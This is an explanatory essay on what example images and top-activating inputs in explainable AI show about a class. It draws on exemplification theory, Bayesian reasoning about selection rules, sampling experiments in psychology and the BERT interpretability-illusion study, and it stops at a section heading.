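# What an explanatory example stands for: typical members, all members or a minority of a class

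## The question an example leaves open

An explanatory example is a particular case shown to inform an audience about other cases. Tailors and naturalists use such examples, and so do artificial intelligence researchers, often to explain image classifiers, which are programs that give each picture a label from a fixed list. The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks. They learn to sort pictures during training instead of following handwritten rules, and even experts find what they learn hard to interpret. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to make such systems understandable. Many of its methods produce a picture in answer to a question like "why does the classifier label these images 'robin'?"

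The philosopher Sara Mann (2024), in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, asks what a viewer can learn from such a picture. Suppose a method presents an image of a robin, and the viewer correctly gathers that the reddish breast and face are what matter in it. The viewer can then take the image to stand for all images with a reddish breast and face. Mann points out that the image itself usually doesn't show whether those are the typical images in the "robin" class, all of them, or only a small part. That depends on how the image was chosen or generated, so the method has to supply the answer.

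### How a swatch stands for cloth

This argument draws on an account of exemplification, which Catherine Elgin (2011) introduces in *Making Manifest* with a tailor's swatch. A swatch of herringbone tweed has the herringbone pattern and also refers to it, because tailor and customer treat the swatch as a sample of that pattern. An object exemplifies a property when it both has the property and refers to it. A property can be any characteristic, including one that has no name. An object must have a property to exemplify it, so a swatch of seersucker cannot exemplify herringbone. Mann makes the same point with a pencil. If someone declares that the pencil represents a robin, it then denotes the bird, but it does not gain any of the robin's characteristics to show. Having a property is also not enough. The tweed swatch is square and frayed at the edges, but it is not ordinarily used as a sample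 of squareness or fraying.

In *Ways of Worldmaking*, Nelson Goodman (1978), on whose work Elgin builds, tells of a customer who orders upholstery fabric exactly like the sample and receives several hundred small pieces with zigzag edges. Some months later she picks out a chocolate cupcake and orders enough for fifty guests, and the bakery delivers a single enormous cake. The cupcake was a sample of size and shape, but the swatch was not, and Goodman denies that any fixed list of properties would cover both. Even the same swatch can be a sample of size and shape if someone holds it up to show what an upholsterer's sample is.

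The extension of a property is the set of all things that have it. A swatch that exemplifies herringbone refers indirectly to everything else with that pattern. Elgin says that the swatch typifies the extension of herringbone, meaning that all and only the members of that set have the exemplified property. The word is a little misleading, because a thing that typifies an extension in this sense need not be typical of anything. A robin image that exemplifies a reddish breast typifies the set of reddish-breasted images by definition, and would do so even if only three such images existed.

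### Which property, and how much of the class

Anyone who interprets an example has to work out which property it exemplifies. Elgin describes a naturalist who points to a plant in the woods as an example of poison ivy. His companions may still wonder how closely another plant has to match it, and whether the size or orientation of the leaves matters. The tweed swatch may likewise exemplify herringbone in general or one particular brown and blue herringbone. Mann, drawing on Elgin's later book *True Enough*, distinguishes an example's exemplified characteristics from inert ones, which are irrelevant, and from scaffolding, such as the small arrows in a field guide that direct the reader's eye to a field mark. Both philosophers call such additional information stage setting, and it can help a great deal in identifying the property.

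It does much less for the other matter, which is how the extension relates to the reference class, the set about which the example should inform us. An arrow at the robin's breast makes the property plain, and the viewer still has no idea how many images in the class share it. Write R for the reference class and E for the extension of the exemplified property. The quantity at issue is then the fraction of R that lies inside E, or the class share:

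class share = |R ∩ E| / |R|

where the bars count members. On the full reading of an example, every member of the class has the property and the class share is 1. On the minority reading, only a small part of the class has it. On the typical reading, the typical members have it, and what that implies for the share depends on what "typical" means. Take 1,000 images that a classifier labels "robin". A reddish breast might appear in all 1,000, in 700 or in 40, and the image on the viewer's screen could be the same one each time.

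The share of the class that has the property also depends on how the property is described. Nearly every image in the class may show a beak, fewer will show a reddish breast, and perhaps a handful will show a reddish breast on a bird that faces left on a birch branch. Viewers need to decide which of these properties the image exemplifies before they can ask what share of the class has it.

Even when the share is 1, the extension can reach beyond the class. Mann mentions the red-breasted flycatcher as a useful contrast to the robin. If the classifier keeps the two birds apart, some images with reddish breasts fall outside the "robin" class. Under the full reading, a viewer can then infer a reddish breast from the label "robin", but can't infer the label from a reddish breast. This matters because Mann ties understanding a class to being able to judge whether a new image belongs to it, and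 for that the viewer also needs to know how much of E lies inside R.

Several examples can show more variety than one. Mann notes that a robin's upperparts can be gray, olive or brown, so three images can cover the whole class even if each represents only a minority of it. But the images don't show whether the colours are equally common or one of them accounts for 98 per cent of the class.

### Three senses of "typical"

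People tend to assume that an example stands for typical members, but this is the least definite reading. A typical member may be of the most common kind, fall in the middle with other members on either side, or show the property strongly. Suppose someone scores the redness of the breast in nine robin images from 0 to 10 and gets 2, 2, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The most common score is 2, the median is 6 and the highest is 10, so a pale bird, a moderately red one and a vivid one could each be called the typical robin of this set. The mean is about 5.7, and no image has that score.

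Parker (2014), in *School-Based Data Teams Ask the Darnedest Questions About Statistics*, uses the theory of exemplification to class medians and means as moderate exemplars. He adds that these averages are sometimes fictive. His teachers met this difficulty when they asked what an average means if no student is average. An artificial image raises a similar difficulty, since it may stand for a class without matching any picture in it.

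The idea that a good example strongly displays its property comes from teaching. Mann, again following Elgin, suggests making an example easy to interpret by choosing a typical instance that has the relevant features to a high degree and displays them prominently. If "typical" means common or central, none of the nine images is both typical and very red. The vivid bird is the best choice for getting a viewer to notice that the property is redness, but it is a poor guide to how red the birds in the class usually are.

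An extreme case can support a conclusion about ordinary cases if an assumption connects them. Elgin discusses an experiment in which investigators give mice massive doses of bisphenol-A, a chemical used in plastic, to find out whether it causes cancer. They interpret the result as evidence about bisphenol-A and mammals in general because they assume that the effects of large amounts over a short period in small mammals reflect those of relatively smaller amounts over a long period in larger ones. Without that assumption, the result would apply only to heavily dosed mice. A researcher who shows the reddest robin and draws a conclusion about the rest relies on a similar assumption and should state it.

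### Samples with an unknown result

A tailor who cuts a swatch already knows what the bolt of cloth is like. Most users of XAI methods look at examples to find out what a classifier does, so nobody yet has an answer to check the example against. Two of Elgin's cases fit their position better. In the first, a mining inspector samples the air in a shaft to learn something not yet known about the gases there, and the sample turns out to contain, say, .002 per cent carbon monoxide. That figure might hold throughout the mine or only at a certain depth. In the second, a pollster surveys opinions on an economic crisis, and the question is whose opinions the poll represents. The answer that it represents those who share the opinions voiced is, in Elgin's words, "true, safe, and uninformative". An informative answer, such as likely voters, a demographic group or the population at large, is risky.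 Good design and analysis of the poll reduce the risk, but such an answer always depends on background assumptions that could be wrong.

We can likewise say that the robin image stands for the images with the same reddish breast, which is indisputable but tells us little. A claim about what share of the class those images make up, like the claim about likely voters, needs evidence from outside the picture.

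In discussing fair samples, Goodman asks what that support could be. He draws five patches of equal area that might all come from one bolt of cloth. Only one may be a fair sample, because the others cut through the motif or show it in a misleading orientation. He then describes two criteria of fairness for a sample from a barrel of mixed grass seed. The first is that the sample contains the kinds of seed in the same proportions as the barrel. The second is that someone drew it fairly, by stirring the barrel thoroughly and taking seed from various levels without prejudice. A person who knows the proportions in the barrel can apply the first criterion. Nobody knows the proportions in sea water or drinking water, so people rely on the second and hope that a fair draw yields a match.

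For Goodman, a fair sample is one that people may rightly project to the whole or to further samples, though he does not claim that it will always match the whole. "Rightly" refers to good practice, which consists of habits that people keep revising as predictions fail. He concedes that stirring a barrel of seed may look like rain-dancing, and says that justifying such procedures may mean showing that they are authoritative rather than reliable. This helps little if someone wants to know whether a class share is 0.7 or 0.04, though probability theory offers more when the draw is random. The classifier case is also often easier than sea water, because if the reference class is a stored collection of images and someone can recognise the property in each of them, a count gives the class share directly and the criterion of matching applies after all.

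Goodman also observes that a barrel may hold two kinds of seed in equal parts while every package filled from it holds only one kind. A statement that is true of the whole barrel can therefore be false of every package people buy. Similarly, a reddish breast could appear in half the photographs in a "robin" class, but in all of those from one source and none of those from another.

### Whether an intention could settle it

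Textor (2008) rejects part of Goodman's theory and offers a rival based on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that one person can communicate something to another by providing evidence that does not depend on anyone's intentions and letting the other draw the obvious conclusion. The motive for the change is a circularity in Goodman's account, which van der Berg (2012) sets out in *Towards defending a semantic theory of expression in art*. Goodman distinguishes the properties an object exemplifies from those it merely has by saying that it exemplifies the properties it displays, but he then explains displaying as exemplifying. On Textor's account, objects do not select their own properties for attention; "people do so". When a concertmaster plays a note before a performance, the players must both hear the pitch and recognise that he intends them to become aware of it.

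This account fits the concertmaster, who knows which note he is playing, but it extends only partly to the mining inspector. She can intend her flask as a sample of the air in the whole mine or only of the air at one depth, and colleagues who recognise her intention will take it that way. She can also intend them to attend to the gases and ignore the temperature. But before the analysis she cannot intend them to become aware of .002 per cent carbon monoxide, because she does not know the figure. A defender of Textor could reply that she intends them to notice whatever proportion the analysis finds, and that the air in the flask is evidence of that proportion regardless of her intentions. This reply seems fair, but it concedes the point that matters here, because no intention makes the air elsewhere in the mine match the air in the flask. Whether they match depends on the air itself, and the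 reason for believing that they do depends on how she took the sample.

So intention can determine the reference class and the kind of property, but how many members of that class have the property is a matter of fact. Elgin draws a parallel distinction between examples that transfer information and examples that serve as sources of it. With software, the gap between intention and fact is even wider. A method's developers may intend it to return typical members of a class, but the program may return an oddity that none of them has ever looked at. Mann does not enter this dispute. She takes reference for granted, reasoning that people use an explainability method to answer a specific question and interpret its output with that question in mind.

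### Which class, and from which data

The specific question has to include a reference class for the three readings to apply to. Mann chooses images rather than birds, and specifically the images that the classifier labels "robin", which can differ from the images that actually show robins.

The second choice, between the real class and the predicted class, can reverse the answer. Mann notes that a classifier may have learned to respond to watermarks or backgrounds that human viewers don't notice. Suppose a collection has 1,000 real robin photographs, 100 of them with a watermark, and the classifier relies on the watermark and labels 110 images "robin", including those 100. An example that exemplifies the watermark then stands for 10 per cent of the real robin images and about 91 per cent of the predicted ones. The minority reading therefore fits the real class, and something close to the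 full reading fits the predicted class. Someone who wants to understand the classifier needs the predicted class, while someone who wants to learn about photographs of robins needs the real one.

The source of the data matters as much. Mann discusses a skin cancer classifier trained mostly on data from light-skinned people. She warns that an exemplar of its "melanoma" class does not necessarily represent what the classifier does with data from people with darker skin, and that users may need to know this. In an invented example, the classifier labels 1,000 images "melanoma", 950 from patients with light skin and 50 from patients with darker skin. The exemplified property appears in 900 of the 950 and in 5 of the 50. The class share is 90.5 per cent, which seems to strongly support the typical reading, but the share among patients with darker skin is 10 per cent. As with Goodman's barrel,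 the figure for the whole is correct but does not hold for a particular portion. If the rates within each group stayed the same, a clinic where half of the images labelled "melanoma" came from patients with darker skin would see a share of about 52 per cent.

A property can also be common in a class without the classifier using it. Most robin photographs may include a branch, for example, and the classifier may ignore branches. Mann wants examples to exemplify features that the classifier typically relies on, and she allows that a reddish face can be one of them even if the classifier still recognises a robin whose face is behind leaves. An example by itself doesn't show how common a property is within the class or how much it contributes to the label.

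### What Mann takes the methods to show

Mann sorts the methods by the kind of picture they produce. Some present actual members of a class:

- prototypes, which are images chosen to represent clusters in the data of a class, sometimes together with "criticisms" that the prototypes represent badly;
- influential training images, which had a large impact on the model's parameters or predictions;
- images from a dataset that most strongly activate a unit, that is, a neuron or other internal component whose response to an input researchers can measure.

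Other methods mark the influential areas within one image, usually as a heatmap. Still others generate an artificial image that maximizes a unit's response or the score for a whole class.

Most of her criticism concerns the choice of property. Photographs are full of irrelevant detail, and she calls examples that are easy to misread for this reason "samples". She calls examples "exemplars" if someone has designed or chosen them to make the relevant features stand out, as in a field guide drawing, and she thinks generated images come closest to this. She also criticizes heatmaps for leaving the class unclear, because each explains a single prediction and it is often hard to tell which other images the explanation applies to. She makes a partial exception for Anchors, a method that produces if-then rules that hold for a specific range of cases.

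Mann is more confident about the remaining methods than her own argument warrants. She regards it as relatively clear that prototypes, influential training images, strongly activating images and generated images are meant to typify the extension of typical members of the class. But this is only what the people who built the methods aim for, and the four selection rules differ a good deal. A rule that selects representatives of clusters has some connection with what is common or central. A rule that selects the strongest response finds members that are typical, if at all, only in the sense of showing something strongly, and they may lie at the far end of a class whose ordinary members look quite different. Large influence on training is not obviously typicality in any of the three senses, since an image might be influential because few others resemble it. Whether any of these procedures returns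 typical members therefore has to be determined from the procedure itself and, where someone has counted, from the class share.

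## What can be inferred when the selection rule is known

Suppose that a classifier labels 1,000 images "robin" and that a reddish breast appears in all of them, in 80 per cent or in 5 per cent. A viewer considers these three class shares equally likely. A program then displays one image from the class, and the bird in it has a reddish breast. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the viewer's new probabilities:

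P(share | image, rule) ∝ P(image | share, rule) × P(share)

P(share) is the probability of a class share before the viewer sees the image, here one third. P(image | share, rule), the likelihood, is the probability that the program would display an image with a reddish breast if the class had that share and the program followed that selection rule. For each share, the viewer multiplies these two probabilities and divides the product by the sum of the products for all shares. Because the likelihood depends on the rule, the same image can support quite different conclusions under different rules.

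### One image under four rules

If the program draws an image at random, the likelihoods equal the shares, which are 1, 0.8 and 0.05. They add up to 1.85, so the new probabilities are 1/1.85, 0.8/1.85 and 0.05/1.85, or about 54, 43 and 3 per cent. One random image is strong evidence against the smallest share, but only weak evidence for "all" over "most".

Now suppose the program scores every image in the class and displays the highest-scoring one, and that images with a reddish breast always score above images without one. The displayed image will have a reddish breast whichever share is correct, since even the 5 per cent class contains 50 such images. All three likelihoods are 1, so the probabilities stay at one third each and the viewer learns only that the share is not zero.

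A program might also look for an image unlike the common type. If only 5 per cent of the class have a reddish breast, the program will pick an image that has one. If 80 per cent have it, the program will pick an image without it. If all have it, no image is unusual in this respect. If the program returns no image in that case, an image showing a reddish breast can only mean a share of 5 per cent. But some programs might return an arbitrary image instead, and then shares of 100 and 5 per cent would be equally probable. Whether the image stands for all members or a minority could therefore depend on a detail of the software that few users would think to look up.

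Displaying the lowest-scoring image has the opposite effect. If even that image has a reddish breast, every image above it must have one too.

| How the program chose the image | Share is 100% | Share is 80% | Share is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 54% | 43% | 3% |
| Highest score | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Unlike the common type (no image if there is none) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Lowest score | 100% | 0% | 0% |

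A viewer who does not know the rule must average over the possible rules. If a random draw and the highest score seem equally likely, the likelihoods become 1, 0.9 and 0.525, and the probabilities are about 41, 37 and 22 per cent.

### Ten images instead of one

Ten random images that all show a reddish breast are much better evidence than one. The likelihoods are then 1, 0.8¹⁰ and 0.05¹⁰, so the probability is about 90 per cent for the full reading, about 10 per cent for the 80 per cent share and almost zero for the 5 per cent share. Ten images from the top of the ranking leave all three probabilities at one third.

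More images also do little to help a viewer who is unsure which of these two rules the program followed. After ten matching images, the probability that the share is 100 per cent rises from 41 to 49 per cent, but the probability that it is 5 per cent also rises, from 22 to 24 per cent. The viewer would expect an unbroken run of matches if nearly every image has a reddish breast, but also if the program selects images with reddish breasts.

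In practice nobody can limit the possibilities to three shares in advance, but a confidence bound does not require this. If s is the share of the class with the property, ten independent random draws all show the property with probability s¹⁰. This probability is 0.05 when s is about 0.74 and smaller when s is lower, so a statistician would say with 95 per cent confidence that the share is above about 74 per cent. The 95 per cent describes the method, which sets the bound too high in at most one case in twenty. If 59 random images all show the property, the bound rises to about 95 per cent, and with 299 it rises to about 99 per cent.

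No such bound follows from the ten highest-scoring of 1,000 images. If only ten images in the class have a reddish breast, those ten will fill the screen, so the display is compatible with a share as low as 1 per cent. It rules out only smaller shares, because the ten images shown are themselves 1 per cent of the class.

Random images can also miss a whole subgroup. If a subgroup makes up 5 per cent of the class, ten random draws will miss it entirely with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. In the invented "melanoma" class described earlier, 50 of 1,000 images came from patients with darker skin. Someone who looked at ten random images would usually see none of them and would have no reason to suspect that the property is rare in that group. It takes 59 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. A researcher who knows about the groups can draw from each separately,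 but that doesn't help with a subgroup nobody has identified. If the subgroup's images all have low scores, ten images from the top of the ranking will never include one.

### Why one exception counts for more than many matches

One image in the class without a reddish breast refutes the full reading, however the program chose it. The viewer only needs to be sure that the image belongs to the class and lacks the property. Matching images don't prove the full reading as easily. Someone who has found a reddish breast in 999 of the 1,000 images still can't rule out an exception in the last.

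The 90 per cent figure for the full reading depends on the viewer having given one third of the initial probability to a share of exactly 100 per cent, so it does not contradict this. A viewer who starts with all shares from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely will, after ten random matches, assign 95 per cent probability to a share above about 76 per cent and zero probability to a share of exactly 100 per cent.

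The lowest-scoring image established the full reading only because the program had scored every member of the class and the score perfectly separated images with the property from images without it. If the score were only correlated with a reddish breast, the image would not prove the full reading, but looking where exceptions are most likely would still test it much better than collecting more top-scoring images. The typical reading allows a few exceptions, so a single counterexample is little evidence against it unless the viewer also knows how common such cases are.

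### Starting from the class or from the property

So far the program has started from the class, and the viewer has checked what its members are like. A researcher could instead start from the property, by collecting images with a reddish breast and then looking up their labels. If R is again the reference class and E is the set of images with the property, random draws from R are evidence about the class share, |R ∩ E| / |R|, while random draws from E are evidence about |R ∩ E| / |E|, the fraction of reddish-breasted images that the classifier labels "robin".

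These fractions can differ greatly. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 "robin" images have a reddish breast and that only five images outside the class have one. A viewer could see ten reddish-breasted birds labelled "robin" under either selection rule. Drawing ten images at random from the 55 with reddish breasts would produce such a set about 35 per cent of the time, while drawing ten at random from the class would produce one less than once in a trillion attempts.

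Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, describe selection as a filter S that removes some observations before anyone sees them. S(d) is 1 if observation d gets through and 0 if it doesn't, and the probability of a hypothesis h becomes

P(h | d, S) ∝ S(d) P(d | h) P(h)

Read literally, this formula would make selection irrelevant, because S(d) is 1 for anything a person has observed, whichever hypothesis is true. Selection matters only when the likelihood is calculated over just the observations that can pass the filter, as in their detailed model. If only small birds can pass, the likelihood is the probability that a small bird has the property. If only animals with the property can pass, it is the probability that an animal with the property is a small bird. The absence of large birds is therefore informative only when the filter would have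 let them through.

### Whether people take the rule into account

In 2009, the psychologists Chris Lawson and Charles Kalish tested how the way examples are selected affects what people infer from them. They asked 72 students to imagine studying animals on a newly discovered island, and every student saw the same 20 robins with "plaxium" blood, an invented type. One group learned that the lab happened to have a collection of robins, then found out each bird's blood type. Another learned that the animals had all tested positive for plaxium, then found out that each was a robin. A third group heard that assistants had caught the first animals they met, and a fourth heard nothing about selection. All the students then estimated how many of ten new robins, pigeons, owls, ostriches, lizards and mice would have plaxium blood.

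When the animals were selected by species, 11 of 18 students gave at least two of the three other kinds of bird an estimate at least as high as the one for robins. Only 3 of 18 did so when the animals were selected by blood type. The difference in average estimates was less clear. After correction for multiple comparisons, the two groups differed reliably only in their estimates for owls. Lawson and Kalish then ran a version with several species of songbird, in which 54 students chose 20 of 50 boxes to open, to make it more obvious that they were seeing a sample. Students who knew that the boxes held plaxium-positive animals now gave every other kind of bird lower estimates than songbirds, while students who knew that the boxes held songbirds did not.

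Both patterns make sense. If any animal with plaxium could have turned up and only songbirds did, plaxium is probably rare in other animals. The result that matters more for class shares is that, in both experiments, the students' estimates for new birds of the kind they had seen were about equally high under the two rules, although a search for plaxium would have excluded every bird without it. Lawson and Kalish suggest that the students assumed that animals of one species share a blood type. That assumption is reasonable for blood but not for the colours in a class of images. A viewer who made the same assumption about images would see ten picked for their reddish breasts and conclude, without justification, that most of the class looks like that.

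Hayes and colleagues adapted the task and found the same difference among 100 students. Showing some of these students five animals without plaxium sharply narrowed their generalisations when selection had started from the category. It had no clear effect when selection had started from the property, presumably because the absence of other animals from the sample had already suggested the same conclusion. In a second experiment, 225 people learned about rocks on a distant planet. A robot had either collected small rocks because its claw could hold nothing larger, or picked the first rocks that a plaxium-sensitive camera detected. The groups did not clearly differ after two rocks, but the evidence of a difference was strong after six and stronger after twelve. A Bayesian reasoner would behave roughly this way, since two small rocks in a row could easily be chance.

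Explaining the rule also helps after people have seen the examples. In *Changing your mind about the data*, Hayes, Pham and colleagues (2024) gave 281 people the bird version of the task and explained the rule either before or after most of the sample. The average rating on a ten-point scale was 5.1 when selection had started from the category and 4.4 when it had started from the property, and the timing of the explanation made little difference. In further experiments, people replaced a mistaken account of the rule with a corrected one. Late explanations had little effect in earlier work with the unfamiliar rocks, and the researchers attribute the better result to the familiar animals. A caption under a set of images could therefore work even if viewers read it last, at least when they know the subject.

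Individuals vary widely around these averages. Goswami and Hayes (2023), in *Training Sensitivity to Biased Samples in Inductive Reasoning*, gave 170 people problems of both kinds and found that 84 of them, or 49 per cent, did not generalise more narrowly when selection had started from the property. The researchers then trained everyone with worked examples about coloured balls in a bag. The gain across the whole group was not statistically significant, but those 84 people improved. Some of their improvement may be regression to the mean, because people chosen for low scores on one test tend to score higher on the next even without training, and this experiment had no untrained group. An earlier experiment that compared trained and untrained groups did find a benefit, but each person had to learn only one of the two rules, which is easier than telling them apart.

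### Missing cases and stated rates

People can understand a rule and still not use it. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding others only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants had to answer questions about this procedure correctly before they could begin.

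In one task, a participant who followed the first number saw 130, 130, 150 and 70. The computer would have shown any other number above 100, so the two missing numbers must be below 100, and their expected value is 70 each. The best estimate is (130 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70 + 70) / 6, or about 103. Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 120, and a substantial fraction of participants did the equivalent of this. For 60 per cent of participants, the most frequent response was either fully correct or ignored the missing numbers completely. An on-screen reminder to think about the missing numbers cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many people could do the sum but had not thought of those numbers.

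Averaging the visible numbers means treating a selected set as a random one, the same mistake as reading ten top-scoring robins as ten random robins. Enke's participants worked with numbers and had every detail of the rule, while viewers of images usually have less information. A small-print label such as "highest-scoring images" seems unlikely to be enough to prevent this mistake. Viewers would be helped more by a caption that also includes what is missing, such as "960 images in this class have no reddish breast".

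Such a caption states a base rate, the frequency of something in the whole population. News reports often combine a base rate with a vivid case, as when an article describes one patient at length and covers the rarity of the side effect in half a sentence. Readers may remember the patient and forget the rate. Hayes and colleagues point out that the problems in the classic experiments on base-rate neglect state the rate briefly and describe the individual in detail. People use the rate more when it is given more space.

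Their own experiments with rocks fit this. They told 789 people that large rocks were either common or rare, with a picture showing six rocks of one size for each rock of the other. If large rocks are rare, their absence from a set of plaxium-positive rocks is weak evidence that they lack plaxium. The base rate influenced people's ratings, but not clearly in this way, and three similar experiments gave much the same result. In a further experiment with 423 people, the researchers raised the ratio to about 25 to 1 and added a screen showing the two quantities side by side. This time people allowed for the rarity of large rocks. Because the ratio and the presentation changed together, it is unclear which mattered, and the experiment tested how common the unseen rocks were, not a class share. Still, the result is a reason to make a class share as prominent as the image beside it.

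### Examples chosen to teach

People who give examples often want them to be helpful, and an audience that knows this can infer more from them. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee describe two extreme assumptions from earlier models. Under strong sampling, someone deliberately produces positive examples of a concept, while under weak sampling, the examples arise whether or not they belong to the concept.

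*The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) describes a learner who hears that dogs and wolves produce a substance called leptine. The learner considers three hypotheses equally likely: that all 36 species of canine produce it, all 4,000 placental mammals, or all 5,000 mammals. Under weak sampling, each hypothesis keeps a probability of one third, because all three fit the evidence. Under strong sampling, a teacher picks two animals at random from the full list of leptine producers. The probability of picking dogs and then wolves is 1/36 × 1/35 if only canines are on the list, and 1/5,000 × 1/4,999 if all mammals are, a ratio of almost 20,000 to 1. The canine hypothesis therefore gets more than 99 per cent of the probability. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) called this preference for the smallest hypothesis that fits the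 examples the size principle.

The size principle can help identify which property an image exemplifies. Suppose that 10,000 images in a collection show a beak and 500 of those also show a reddish breast. If someone illustrates one of these properties by picking three images at random from those that show it, and all three show a reddish breast, the evidence favours the reddish breast by (10,000/500)³, or 8,000 to 1. If the person picked the images regardless of the property, they favour neither. The principle favours the property that fewer images show, and when every image with one property also has the other, the narrower property can never cover a larger share of the class. Three very similar examples may therefore persuade a viewer of the right property while suggesting that it covers only a small part of the class.

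Hayes and colleagues told 184 people either that someone had deliberately chosen three examples to show the variety of living things with a property, or that a student had found them by opening a book at random pages. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that all members of a larger group had the property. They gave higher ratings to varied examples, such as dogs, rats and whales for mammals, than to similar ones, such as rabbits, raccoons and squirrels. The gap was larger among those told that someone had chosen the examples. If a helpful person shows only similar examples, there were probably no more varied ones to show. But about 30 per cent of the people in that group rated varied examples little or no higher than similar ones. Each group also rated six other sets of examples, mixed in with these, that were designed to reinforce its instructions, so the instructions alone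 may not explain the whole difference.

A teacher can do more than pick at random from a list of correct examples. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths studied teachers who choose examples for the effect these will have on a learner. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply this idea, known as Bayesian teaching, to the explanation of AI systems. The probability that a teacher T chooses an explanation x for a target belief Θ is

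P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′)

where the sum runs over all available explanations x′. P_L(Θ | x) is the probability that the learner L would arrive at the target belief after seeing x, and P(x) is the explanation's initial probability, which can penalise complicated ones. Suppose that the target belief is that a classifier relies on reddish breasts, and that a vivid robin, a pale one and one half hidden by leaves would lead the learner to it with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If P(x) is equal for all three, the teacher picks them with probabilities of 60, 33 and 7 per cent. A program that always takes the best explanation will display the vivid robin every time. How common vivid robins are has no influence on the choice, unless the designer builds it into P(x) or the target.

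Yang and colleagues describe applying this method to an image classifier. A statistical model learned an average for each class from all the training data. For each class, the program then chose the three training images that would make those averages most probable if the same model had learned from those images alone. The proposed test is whether such examples help people predict which of two labels the classifier will give an image.

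Images chosen in this way may represent a class together without being typical individually. The nine robins from earlier have redness scores of 2, 2, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, with a mean of about 5.7. For a simplified learner who just averages three images, scores of 2, 7 and 8 give exactly the right mean, while the more central 5, 6 and 7 give 6. The program would therefore prefer 2, 7 and 8, although none of them is within a point of the mean. A viewer who averages these images will learn the mean redness of the class, but would be wrong to take each one as a typical robin.

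Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong model of the learner produces unreliable and confusing explanations, and they want researchers to test the model separately. The sampling experiments give a reason to test it against individuals as well as averages. If about half of viewers disregard how the examples were chosen, examples selected using a single model of the learner will suit many viewers poorly.

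## The inputs that activate a unit most strongly

To find out what a unit in a neural network does, researchers often look at the inputs it responds to most. They run a dataset through the network, record the unit's activation for each input, sort the inputs by activation and examine the top ten or twenty. If all are photographs of dogs with floppy ears, they conclude that the unit detects floppy ears. The procedure needs no further training and works for any part of a network whose response is a number.

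A language model's inputs are passages of text, which it processes as sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). A unit usually has a separate activation at each token, and researchers can rank passages by their highest activation at any token. The reference class is then all passages that activate the unit, and the class share is the fraction of them with whatever property the top passages have in common.

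### Twenty passages out of 100,000

Suppose that 100,000 passages in a collection activate a unit, and that a researcher reads the 20 that activate it most strongly and finds that all of them are recipes. Those 20 are the top 0.02 per cent of the class. If the researcher divides the class by strength into ten bands of equal size, all 20 fall in the top band and make up only 0.2 per cent of it. The other 99,980 passages could also be recipes, or they could be invoices, building plans and other texts that list quantities and activate the unit less strongly. As with the highest-scoring robins earlier, the examples are compatible with a wide range of shares, and recipes could make up anywhere from 0.02 to 100 per cent of the class.

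A larger collection makes the top examples less representative. If the researcher collects ten times as much text and 1,000,000 passages activate the unit, the top 20 are 0.002 per cent of the class, and unusual passages have ten times as many chances to reach the list. Twenty passages drawn at random from either collection would be about equally informative.

### One neuron in four collections

The pattern shared by the top inputs can also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that converts a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activation of one neuron and used it to rank 624,712 sentences. The sentences came from four collections, one of Quora questions, two of Wikipedia sentences and one of sentences from online novels.

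Among the 164,246 Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

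To find out how common this was, the researchers showed each set of ten sentences to two annotators, who knew which collection the sentences came from but not how they were chosen. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all 768 numbers) or ten random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons, 27 of the 33 for random directions and only 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences. Across the four collections, each neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns.

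The result for random directions undermines the usual inference most. The top sentences for an arbitrary mixture of 768 neurons looked as meaningful as those for a single neuron, though there is little reason to expect such a mixture to represent a single concept. A clear pattern among a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron encodes that pattern.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. First, the collections occupy different regions of the space that the 768 numbers define, and a simple classifier could tell from the numbers alone which collection most sentences came from. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the few sentences at the edge of a region tend to have something in common, whichever direction is used to rank them. Similarly, the most northerly towns in Italy are Alpine and mostly German-speaking, while those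 in Norway are Arctic fishing ports. Each list has an obvious theme, but neither theme is what "north" means. Third, the annotators differed widely in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 in 25 sets.

Unusual sentences also fill many of the lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric reached the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1 per cent of questions farthest from the rest accounted for 48 per cent of all top activations. These outliers do not fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers left out the farthest 1 per cent and then the farthest 10 per cent.

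Some neurons did follow the same trend in every collection. The researchers divided the sentences into five bands by activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each band. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. This happened in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of the pairs, compared with almost none expected by chance. Such trends are visible across the whole ranking, but the top ten sentences would rarely reveal them.

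### Labels written by a language model

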